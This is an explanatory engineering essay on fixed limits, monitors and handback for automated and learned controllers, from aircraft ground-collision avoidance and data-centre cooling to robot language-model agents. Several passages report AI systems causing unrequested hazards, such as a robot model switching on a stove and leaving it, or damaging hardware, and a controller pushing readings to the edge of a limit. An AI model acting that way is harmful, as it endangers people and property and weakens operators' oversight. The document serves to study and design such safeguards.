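The proof that an aircraft stays safe applies to a mathematical model of it. Singletary and colleagues modeled the jet as a single point that responds to commands with a simple lag. The real response was more complicated, which caused the excess g. They could have prevented this by setting the command limit slightly below 4 g.

Larger errors need larger margins. If the aircraft in the dive example can pull only a net 3 g instead of 4 g, the pull-up takes 182 m instead of 137 m. An aircraft whose takeover was planned for 4 g with less than 45 m of margin would crash. Engineers can allow for this by predicting a range of possible paths and requiring all of them to clear the ground. The extra 45 m makes the system act 0.45 seconds earlier, which uses up almost a third of the 1.5 seconds that pilots will tolerate.

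The monitor also needs the positions of the aircraft and the hazards. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map, so it cannot avoid an obstacle that the map omits. Designers can add checks that incoming data are plausible and that each component is still responding. These checks detect a dead sensor more easily than one that gives believable but wrong readings, as the angle-of-attack sensors on the 737 MAX did.

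The aircraft must also still be able to fly the backup manoeuvre. A pull-up needs enough speed, which is one reason Auto GCAS does not act when the aircraft is too slow. Two hazards can require different manoeuvres, for example when the ground is close below and another aircraft is directly above. Some designs search for one manoeuvre that avoids both hazards. Others deal with the most urgent hazard first, and may break a less important limit, for example by leaving a permitted area.

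Finally, the guarantee covers only the specified limits. Singletary and colleagues left changes in airspeed out of their model, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly while staying within every limit. They suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

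## Data-centre cooling and a distillation column: learned controllers inside fixed limits

The X-62A's learned controllers flew short test flights with a pilot ready to take over. In industry, learned controllers have run cooling plants and a distillation column for months at a time. These processes change slowly enough for a controller to decide every few minutes, and the plants already had conventional controls and limits.

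Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by comparing the numerical rewards that earlier choices earned. In a cooling plant, the reward is usually for using less energy. A program trained only on this reward would switch the cooling off, so the limits have to keep the temperature down.

### One control cycle in a Google data centre

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to follow each recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found carrying out the recommendations too much work and asked whether they could get similar energy savings without making the changes by hand. By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling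 directly at several sites.

It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. The software, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards any combination that would break a limit on a list written by the data centre's operators. It also discards those whose results it cannot predict with enough confidence.
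4. It picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the command against its own limits, then adjusts the equipment.

The local check protects the data centre if the cloud software has a bug or someone enters a wrong value in its list. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the two checks use separate sensors.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the fixed rules that ran it before. If the software breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically and gradually switches to a neutral state. This resembles the Simplex arrangement on aircraft, except that an aircraft's monitor acts before the limit is broken and Google's automatic switch acts afterwards. The limit therefore has to be well below the temperature that would damage the servers.

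Google also confined the controller to a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but Gamble and Gao describe no procedure for deciding when.

### Google's savings figures

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier recommendation system cut cooling energy by around 40%. Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved the energy used per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later.

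All of these are the company's own figures. The 12% and 30% compare the controller with the plant's past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment could account for part of the difference. Google attributes the rise to the growing amount of training data, but its published figures are not enough to separate that effect from other changes over the same months. The figures are also still cited after the systems they describe have gone out of use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) repeated the 40% in January 2026.

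Researchers disagree about whether Google's controller counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out unless a public primary source shows that it was more than a predictive model. In a later paper, staff of DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The label makes little difference to how the limits work, because either way the software predicts the results of many possible commands and discards the ones that would break a limit.

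### A controlled comparison in two buildings

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is much more informative. It reports tests of a learned controller at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

Both sites cool their buildings with chilled water, which absorbs heat from the indoor air and carries it to a chiller. The chiller works like a large refrigerator, passing the heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Trane's existing controller follows hand-written rules that determine which machines run and their target temperatures and flows.

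The learned controller and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after every switch, so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

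These percentages are smaller than Google's, but the comparison is fairer because the two controllers were compared over the same months and Trane had tuned its rules beforehand. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant, where the rules would be less well tuned.

The tests took place while the weather was changing between warm and cool. Savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, when the machines were running near full capacity and the controller had few choices. A building in a hot climate might therefore save less. At one site the savings grew during the test, possibly because of better training data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. The test was too short to separate these causes.

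The researchers work for the companies that built the controller and run the plant's control system, so the evaluation is not independent. The 2026 survey counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### How the controller applied its limits

The controller chose twelve settings. For example, at one site it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4 to 11 °C) and the flow through the second water loop between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations.

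Its limits were of the two types in the hot-water tank example. The software could always obey the 59 command limits by never sending a command that broke one. The other 24 were state limits on measured results such as water temperature. The software could only predict whether a command would keep the plant within these, and the building managers tolerated small violations.

The team trained ten neural networks to make the predictions, using the same data but a different random starting point for each. When the ten predictions agree, the training data probably included plenty of similar cases, so the prediction is more reliable than when they differ. The controller therefore adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions, a measure of their spread, to their average and compares the total with the limit.

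If the water must stay at or below 45 °F, the controller accepts a command with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.3 °F, because the two add up to 44.9 °F. It discards a command with a lower average, 44.4 °F, but a spread of 0.9 °F, because those add up to 45.3 °F.

In most cycles, the controller then chooses the command with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, it experiments by giving uncertain commands a bonus instead, because trying them provides new data. The experiments must also pass the limit check, so they stay inside the limits as long as the controller's predictions are right.

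Early versions of the networks were poor at predicting the effects of commands. Trane's rules had seldom varied their commands, so the historical data contained little evidence of what a different command would do. The networks learned to predict from the weather and the state of the plant, and their predictions hardly changed when the engineers changed the command. Their average error still looked good, but a limit check based on such a network is useless because the network predicts nearly the same result for a safe command and a dangerous one.

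The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. It turned a few dozen of these expected relationships into automatic tests, and relied mainly on the combined score when deciding whether to install a new model. It also discarded the old controller's data and trained only on data from the learned controller, although there was about ten times less of it.

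The team retrained the networks every day, so Friday's controller differed from Monday's, but a building manager could review the written limits once and rely on them all week.

### Limits that nobody had written down

The building managers could tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could use. They, Trane and the researchers worked out the list of limits in long discussions.

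Some of the results were complicated. One temperature limit had the form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

This formula sets a maximum water temperature that changes with conditions. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the target water temperature falls steadily from 50 °F to 42 °F as o₁ rises from 60 °F to 80 °F. At 70 °F outdoors, the target is 46 °F. The water could then be up to 3 degrees warmer, or 49 °F, but a fixed maximum limits it to 48 °F. Some of the values in the formula came from sensors and others from the building manager, who could change them. Someone who adjusts one of these values for comfort may not realise that this also changes a limit on the controller.

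Limits could also contradict one another. For example, one rule might require at least 2,000 gallons a minute for each running chiller, a second might allow each pump no more than 1,800, and a third might allow only one pump per chiller. Each rule seems reasonable by itself, but no command can satisfy all three. In some cycles the learned controller had no permitted command left, so it handed control back to Trane's rules, and the engineers had to work out which limits conflicted.

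Other limits were too tight. The researchers regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those produced by Trane's rules, and several times found that the rules had produced an action the learned controller was forbidden to take. They worked with Trane to relax these limits.

The old controller's record is reasonable evidence that an action is harmless, but only when the action is used as the old controller used it. If Trane's rules exceeded a value for a few minutes on hot afternoons, that is little evidence that a new controller can safely hold the same value all day because it is efficient. The researchers also had an interest in looser limits, because these allowed larger savings. Trane's agreement was a safeguard, although Trane was a partner in the same project. In a chemical plant, such a change would go through management of change, the documented review required before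 anyone alters a limit.

Some requirements covered longer periods than the networks could predict. To avoid wear, a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only the next 15 minutes. The engineers therefore used written rules, rather than the networks, to decide how many chillers to run. They left the order in which the chillers start to the existing system, because balancing use across the chillers takes weeks.

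A simpler danger was that some sensors reported in different units from the limits. If a limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 20 °C (68 °F) appears to be far below the limit when it is actually above it. The team also found sensors whose readings had stuck at one value or jumped suddenly.

### Handing control back

Trane's rules ran the plant by default. The learned controller could act only after an operator had flipped a switch to allow it. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or could not produce a command. Google or Trane could also switch the learned controller off whenever its choices worried them. If either did so, Trane had to flip the switch again by hand before the learned controller could resume.

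This arrangement makes an incomplete list of limits tolerable in an office or a shop. If the list omits something, a person may notice and turn the controller off after the building has been too warm for an hour or so. A plant where the omitted condition leads to a fire needs a separate trip for it, because people may not have an hour to react.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

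Two valves were hard to control. They affect the level of liquid in the column and how much waste heat the column can use in place of fresh steam. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. Conventional automatic control had not worked, so operators adjusted the valves by hand, day and night. Yokogawa, an automation company, gave this task to a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

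The plant gave the software authority in stages. The software first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data, where a mistake could do no damage. In the next stage, it suggested settings and an operator decided whether to use them, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The software's output had to stay within the range allowed by the equipment's safety specifications, and separate interlocks and alarms could act without it.

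Before giving the software control of the valves, the companies checked it against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They also asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The software then controlled the column directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while operators monitored it. Yokogawa (2022) states that the existing interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place, and that the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

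The Liaison Council also describes a related design from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the software's settings go straight to the plant. The software has to warn operators when conditions fall outside those it was trained on. These warnings are a useful addition to a fixed range, because a valve position that is safe in ordinary weather may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The Council asks the designers to keep missed warnings below "a certain level", but gives no figure.

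### What happens when an operator stops the AI

Staff at the plant told Yokogawa that they had no worries, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the AI and go back to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant adjusting them by hand. Google's data centres and Trane's buildings can return to a working automatic controller, but the column would rely on a skill that its operators now seldom practise. ENEOS Materials also gives the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for adopting the AI, so manual control may become less reliable as the plant comes to depend on the software. Regular practice would help operators keep the skill.

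Operators were also unsure about using their authority. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The interlocks work without anyone's permission, but an operator who has to telephone first loses time and may decide not to bother. Clear written permission to stop the controller without asking would remove that delay.

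### Which results come only from the companies

After the first test, the column stayed under AI control for most of a year, and ENEOS Materials then adopted the software for regular use. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam use than under manual control, stable operation in summer and winter, and no products that failed specification. Yokogawa later reported that the liquid level was within 5% of its target, and the plant's goal is to reduce this deviation to about 2%.

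All these figures come from Yokogawa or its customer. They compare steam use with what operators had used before, without alternating days as Luo and colleagues had, so changes in feed, weather or equipment may have contributed to the difference. The government document describes the design but contains no measured results. Yokogawa and JSR supplied the case, and a manager from each company had served on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on AI reliability.

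Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account says that a new version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old model could have stayed in use but the companies preferred a better one. The 2023 statement alone is therefore not enough to justify skipping a review after equipment is modified.

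One of the staff called the current model's reliability "100%". The first test is weak evidence for that figure, because a controller that failed once a year on average would have a 91% chance of getting through the test's 35 days without a failure. Yokogawa has not published how often the interlocks acted or an operator took over, and those counts would be a better measure of safety than the steam savings.

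### From one column to a Saudi gas plant

By 2025 Yokogawa had moved from one column to a larger process. Several copies of the algorithm, each responsible for part of the process, now control a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant that removes acid gases such as carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a chemical called an amine and uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the announcement of the project to 29 October.

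Yokogawa again trained the software on a simulator, then extended its control in three phases until it reached the core of the process. The plant's existing safety functions remain in use. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and far less manual intervention by operators, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

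When a plant uses several controllers, limiting each one's commands does not necessarily limit their combined effect, a problem that did not arise with the column. If one controller reduces the flow of amine and another reduces the steam that cleans it, both may stay within their ranges while the treated gas becomes too acidic. The plant therefore also needs a limit on the gas's acidity. The announcement does not describe how the companies handled this.

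News from 2026 adds little evidence. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* presents the column as a model for other plants, but Yokogawa sponsored the article. No independent evaluation of either plant seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Running close to a limit

A limit is often set where saving more money would start to cause harm, so the cheapest permitted operation is often close to the limit. A chiller uses less energy when it makes warmer water, but the building becomes uncomfortable if the water is too warm. At Fadhili, using less amine and steam saves money, but the gas fails to meet its specification if too little is used.

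Luo and colleagues describe a learned controller that was trying to get the water supplied to a building as close as possible to its upper limit of 45 °F. The sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor that the limit applied to, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main sensor showed exactly 45 °F.

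The researchers present this as an improvement, and it was one if the main sensor was correct. If that sensor was the one reading too low, the water was really at 47 °F, above the limit, while every display showed the plant within it. Under the old setting, the same error would have left the water at the limit. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor creates another problem, because a setting of 47 °F then produces 47 °F water until the controller reacts or someone turns it off.

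Small prediction errors also become frequent violations when a controller always chooses the edge. Suppose that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the spread of the ten networks, and that the controller picks a command exactly at the edge in all 288 cycles of a day:

| Standard deviations added to the prediction | Cycles that exceed the limit |
|---|---|
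| 1 (the margin in the building tests) | about 46 a day |
| 2 | about 7 a day |
| 3 | about one every two and a half days |

The real controller may have done much better than the first row of the table suggests. Luo and colleagues found that it kept within most limits about as often as its predecessor, Trane's rules. It did not always run at the edge of its limits, and a slightly warm building does little harm. But even the largest margin in the table would be far too small if each violation set off a trip that engineers had designed for one demand in ten years.

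The search adds to the problem because it tends to pick commands whose effects the networks have underestimated. Among 100,000 possible commands, some will seem safe and low in energy use only because of such errors. The penalty for uncertainty reduces this problem, except where all ten networks make the same mistake.

A steadier controller should cause fewer trips if its target stays where it was. Yokogawa notes that advanced control lets a plant operate nearer its limits because the readings vary less, and owners have a financial reason to use that opportunity. Suppose a process has a high-temperature trip, and a new controller halves the normal variation:

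| | Old controller | New controller, same target | New controller, target raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal variation (standard deviation) | 2 °C | 1 °C | 1 °C |
| Average distance below the trip | 10 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C |
| Distance in standard deviations | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Result of a sudden 6 °C rise | no trip | no trip | trip |
| Time to the trip if heating sticks on at 1 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

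The last column is less safe than the first against disturbances the controller cannot smooth out, such as a failed pump or a sudden storm, although the two look equally safe when judged by normal variation. If a 6 °C rise happens twice a year, there are now two more demands on the trip each year, and it may need a higher safety integrity level to keep the risk the same. Operators also have half as long to respond.

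Some of the savings in these cases did not come from operating near a limit. Google's controller made unusually cold water in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The campus and shopping-centre controller ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. At Yokkaichi, much of the saving came from replacing steam with waste heat, and the aim of a steadier level is to reduce the operators' workload. An owner can keep such savings without changing the target.

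If the owner does want to move the target, the gap to the trip has to allow for the controller's delay. A controller that acts every five minutes and takes up to one minute to decide may not respond to a change for six minutes. If a chiller fails and the water warms by 0.3 °F a minute, the water will warm by 1.8 °F in that time. With a hard trip at 45 °F, the controller's own limit would then need to be 43.2 °F or lower, with a further allowance for sensor error.

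Counting how often the controller reaches its own limit, hands back control or causes a trip would show whether the gap is wide enough. Handbacks deserve particular attention because the backup takes over a process that is already at its limit. Trane's rules might easily hold water at 43 °F, but have less room to recover if they take over on a hot afternoon when the water is already at 45 °F.

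## Language-model agents and robot foundation models: checking commands before the machine moves

The cooling controllers at Google and Trane chose among settings that engineers already knew, so people could set a limit for each. Language-model agents and robot foundation models take instructions in ordinary language, and nobody can list in advance every command they might produce.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that changes a thermostat's setpoint. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers can combine the two. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a task and then uses a VLA, or a robot's navigation software, as a tool. In a demonstration,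 the model directs the four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack.

### How a harmless instruction becomes a hazardous command

*OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, a VLA, on 87 computer-generated instructions, many of them odd or impossible. A language model labelled 24 of them feasible, and human reviewers agreed with 74 of its 87 labels. OpenVLA completed none of the 24. In 43 of the 87 attempts, it carried out or visibly tried a task from its training instead of the one requested. For example, when an instruction mentioned a plate, the robot tended to handle a bowl, as in the training task "put the bowl on the plate".

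In 13 attempts, the robot created a hazard without being asked to. It knocked over a wine bottle three times and dropped a bowl from a height. When told to put a rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

The instructions were unusual, so these rates do not predict how often OpenVLA fails at familiar tasks. They do show that a check has to examine the action the model proposes, not just the instruction, because a filter for harmful requests would not flag an instruction about a rack and a stove.

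An action can also suit the scene as the model perceives it but not the real scene. For example, a robot may plan a path through an aisle that was empty in the latest camera image but is now blocked. The software reports no error, and the model may assign the plan a high probability. That probability measures how well the action fits the model's training and inputs, so when the inputs are wrong, a high probability is not evidence that the action is safe.

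### An authorisation decision with five outcomes

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review of this problem, proposes that a separate program should judge each command before it reaches the hardware. The program can authorise the command, modify it, block it, fall back to a safe stop or a backup controller, or escalate the decision to a person. The last four are the responses to a limit described for the hot-water tank.

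His example is a warehouse robot with the instruction "move to the target pallet". Its model proposes a speed of 1.2 m/s. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and needs a margin of 0.2 m, so its stopping distance is:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

Something then blocks part of the camera's view, and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. The five outcomes would have these effects:

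| Decision | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| Authorise | It drives at 1.2 m/s, with 0.15 m too little room to stop |
| Modify | It drives at 1.0 m/s, which needs 0.76 m |
| Block | It ignores the new command and continues with the previous one |
| Fall back | It brakes to a stop |
| Escalate | It asks a person, but covers the 0.8 m in 0.67 seconds unless it stops first |

The check should use the worst case that the evidence allows. If the robot's map shows 1.1 m of clear floor but could be wrong by 0.3 m, the check should reject any command to move more than 0.8 m.

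The review defines a silent failure as an authorised command that was wrong for the real situation or lacked sufficient evidence. The second condition covers lucky outcomes. If the robot drives through the blocked view at 1.2 m/s and the aisle happens to be empty, the command is still a silent failure, because the robot would have driven just as fast with a person there. A test that measures only completed tasks would record a success.

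Several separate checks feed the decision. Four of them concern the physical situation:

| Check | Question | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| State | Is the picture of the scene current and reliable? | The map is several seconds old |
| Feasibility | Can the machine do this within its physical limits? | It needs 0.95 m to stop |
| Site rules | May it do this here and now? | The aisle is closed to robots during stocktaking |
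| Timing | Will the action stay safe until it ends? | A forklift is about to cross the aisle |

The other checks test whether the instruction itself is acceptable, whether a fallback is ready, and whether investigators could reconstruct the decision later. The program authorises a command only if it passes every check.

In the warehouse, a filter on the wording passes the instruction because moving to a pallet is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because it relies on the old map. Only the state check can stop the robot, and it must use information that doesn't come from that map, such as the age of the last reading or data from a separate laser scanner. If all the checks use the same camera, they can all fail together, like a cut-out that shares a sensor with its thermostat. Control barrier functions have the same weakness because they depend on the estimated position.

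Requiring every check to pass also means that more good commands are rejected. If each of seven checks wrongly rejects 1% of good commands, and their errors are independent, together they reject 6.8%. A robot that receives a new command every ten seconds would then stop or slow down needlessly about every two and a half minutes. These interruptions give its owner a reason to loosen the checks or turn some off.

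Or founded and runs a company, STATE16. His paper is a literature review with no experiments. He concludes that no existing line of research supplies a complete layer of this kind, but he selected the literature for relevance and does not claim to have covered all of it. The scheme is therefore a useful list of questions to ask about a robot, but the paper does not show that a program can answer them reliably.

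### Rules in the prompt and checks outside the model

The easiest way to give a language model a limit is to write it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot, puts five rules based on ISO 10218-2 in the prompt. The robot must slow down when a person is near, stop when the person is even closer, stop if its camera disconnects, shut down when its battery is low, and stay inside its workspace. The model receives the rules only once, and a separate monitor checks whether they are followed.

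All five are simple thresholds that an ordinary safety function could enforce regardless of the model's output. The researchers treat them as a minimum and plan to add rules that depend on context, where a language model might help in ways that a fixed threshold cannot. For example, a robot might need to keep farther away from somebody carrying a hot pan.

The benchmark uses a camera with no safety rating, so it treats the camera's disconnection as a reason to stop. That rule does not cover a camera that stays connected but gives a wrong distance, such as two metres for a person who is one metre away.

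Other designs put the check outside the model. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a language model plans the task but cannot move the robots on its own, because only a reachability check may approve a speed command. The check calculates where a robot could end up, given the command and the uncertainty about its movement, and rejects the command if any of those places is unsafe.

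*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes two more examples. One system, ETA, decides whether to let each command through, then gives the model a record of what happened and a new observation of the scene, so the model is less likely to plan its next step from an outdated one. Another system, for pouring liquids, checks that the values in the model's request are valid, then that the robot can perform the movement.

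### A simulated robot with and without a monitor

A check before execution cannot catch what goes wrong afterwards, such as a person walking up to an arm that is already moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The robot had six skills, such as grasping and navigation, and four sets of rules, including one for a space shared with people.

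Each arrangement went through 1,000 randomised trials per task. In half of them, the robot requested something it had no permission to do, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, the request was acceptable but a problem arose during the action, such as excessive force or a person coming close. Separate trials measured how well the robot recovered from failures such as a missed grasp.

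| Arrangement | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during an action | Violations that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 60% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 60% | 35% | 65% | 58% |
| Fuller filter before the action (two versions) | 96% | 0% | 100% | 32% and 38% |
| The same filter, plus a monitor and recovery system | 96% | 61% | 22% | 91% |

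The arrangements with zeros in the third column had no monitor, so those zeros are not findings. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the two competing filters, based on the published designs. The 96% figure is more informative. It is the same with and without the monitor, so a designer should not expect adding a monitor to improve the filter.

The 61% follows mostly from sensitivities that the researchers chose. They gave each set of rules a sensitivity, the probability that the monitor detects a violation in a single check. The four values were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.60. The experiment therefore tests how the parts of the system work together, not how well a real camera or force sensor detects danger.

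Qin and colleagues also varied the monitor's sensitivity. It detected 40% of violations at a setting of 0.5 and 96% at the maximum. They say they did not use the maximum everywhere because it would cause more false alarms. However, their results for the different settings include no false-alarm rate, so an engineer cannot tell from them how many more false alarms would come with better detection.

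Detection was worst for people coming close to the robot, at 25%. The monitor checks for people only under its rules for shared spaces, where its sensitivity appears to be 0.9. If a quarter of the trials used those rules, the expected detection rate is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, close to the measured 25%. The monitor would then detect about 90% of approaches under the shared-space rules and none under any others. The choice of rules is therefore a safety setting, because the monitor will not detect a visitor who walks in while the robot is still using the rules for an empty room.

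Neither the filter's 4% miss rate nor the monitor's 39% miss rate supports a SIL claim, because the researchers invented the faults and distributed them evenly among the types. If these rates were real probabilities of failure on demand, 4% would be within the SIL 1 band and 39% would be too high for any SIL.

The filter rejected no legitimate requests, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation. They expect false rejections on real robots. Their proof that no command can bypass the filter assumes that the filter is the only route to the motors. On a real robot, a maintenance port or a remote control may be another route, which engineers have to find and close.

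The checks took less than a microsecond. Sending messages between programs on a real robot typically adds 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which could take up to half of a fast arm's one-millisecond control cycle. This type of filter therefore suits requests such as "grasp the cup" better than individual motor commands, for which Qin and colleagues recommend faster mechanisms, including hardware interlocks.

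### Testing models on physical limits

Another approach is to train the model itself to respect the machine's limits. Google DeepMind has developed the ASIMOV series of tests for this. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presented the first, which examined whether models understand dangerous situations. The paper also tested "constitutions", lists of safety rules at the start of the prompt.

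For the second version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) gave models a picture, along with a description of a robot's limits. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and the user asks the model to point to the objects the robot may lift. Pointing to any forbidden object counted as a violation.

Across 164 such pairs, the models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on limits that depend on the shape and type of the gripper. For one gripper, a simple clamp that could not hold an object if its weight was off-centre, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places to grasp.

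These rates overstate how often a robot would break a limit in ordinary work. The researchers generated the images to be difficult, and kept only those in which people agreed that at least one object was forbidden. An answer with several points also counted as a violation if even one was bad. The models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

A model also can't reliably check some of the limits from a picture. A closed box looks the same whether it holds feathers or tools. A force sensor in the arm measures the load as soon as lifting begins, and that measurement is better than a model's guess about the weight.

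The same models did much better with written descriptions of accidents. The three largest identified the type of injury in 92.3% of cases on average. With video, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40% and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time. Smaller, faster models, which a robot is more likely to need on board, generally scored lower. Allowing the models more computation before they answered improved the results, but more computation takes time.

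Hansen and Xu have since reported Google DeepMind's own results for Gemini Robotics ER 2. They write that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. They also write that it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

Another of its results shows why such a stop should not be the main protection. When the model had to find when an event occurred in a video, such as a cup becoming full, its average error was 0.96 seconds. If a stop command came that late, a robot tool moving at 250 mm/s would travel another 24 cm.

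The model's terms are stricter than the announcement suggests. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. A developer who relied on the model's stop as the only protection for people nearby would appear to break this condition.

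*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest test in the series. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe requests to a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that even a good score does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The contact calculations for collaborative robots support this, since a 6 kg arm and a 12 kg arm need different speed limits near a person's chest even if the same model controls both.

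Other tests measure the robot's movements instead of a model's answers. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) uses 66 simulated scenarios to test 13 types of hazard, including excessive force, hot objects and forbidden areas. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), also a simulation, requires each threshold to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, never from the behaviour of the models under test. This rule would also be useful outside research. Without it, testers might see that most models squeeze a cup with 60 N and set the limit there, although the cup breaks at 40 N. The benchmark's scenes contain no people, so it does not test for harm to people, the most important hazard in a shared workspace.

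### Trials on real robots

Much less of the evidence comes from hardware. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* reports laboratory trials with a four-legged robot and small vehicles, first along a clear path and then with a person moving through the space. Besides the reachability check, the robots had speed limits, fixed boundaries and an emergency stop, and people supervised every trial. The researchers warn that the results are neither a certification nor a guarantee outside the conditions they tested.

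The review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a less protected trial in which researchers let a leading general model directly control a robot's gripper or tool, then stopped the real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. One case can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the problem occurs on real robots as well as in simulated scenes and generated pictures.

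Factories seem to be adopting language-model agents slowly. TechTarget reports that industrial agents mostly coordinate work, for example by checking stock or choosing a technician, and that few organisations use them in production. There is therefore little operating experience with language-model agents that change a temperature or open a valve themselves.

### Permissions for an agent that sets a tank's temperature

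An owner who wanted to give an agent this kind of control could start with a table of permissions. For a hot-water tank with a normal setpoint of 60 °C, it might look like this:

| Request or condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Change of up to 2 °C | The controller makes the change |
| Change of more than 2 °C, up to 5 °C | The controller waits for a named person's approval |
| Change of more than 5 °C | The controller refuses |
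| Water reaches 95 °C | A separate trip cuts off the heat |

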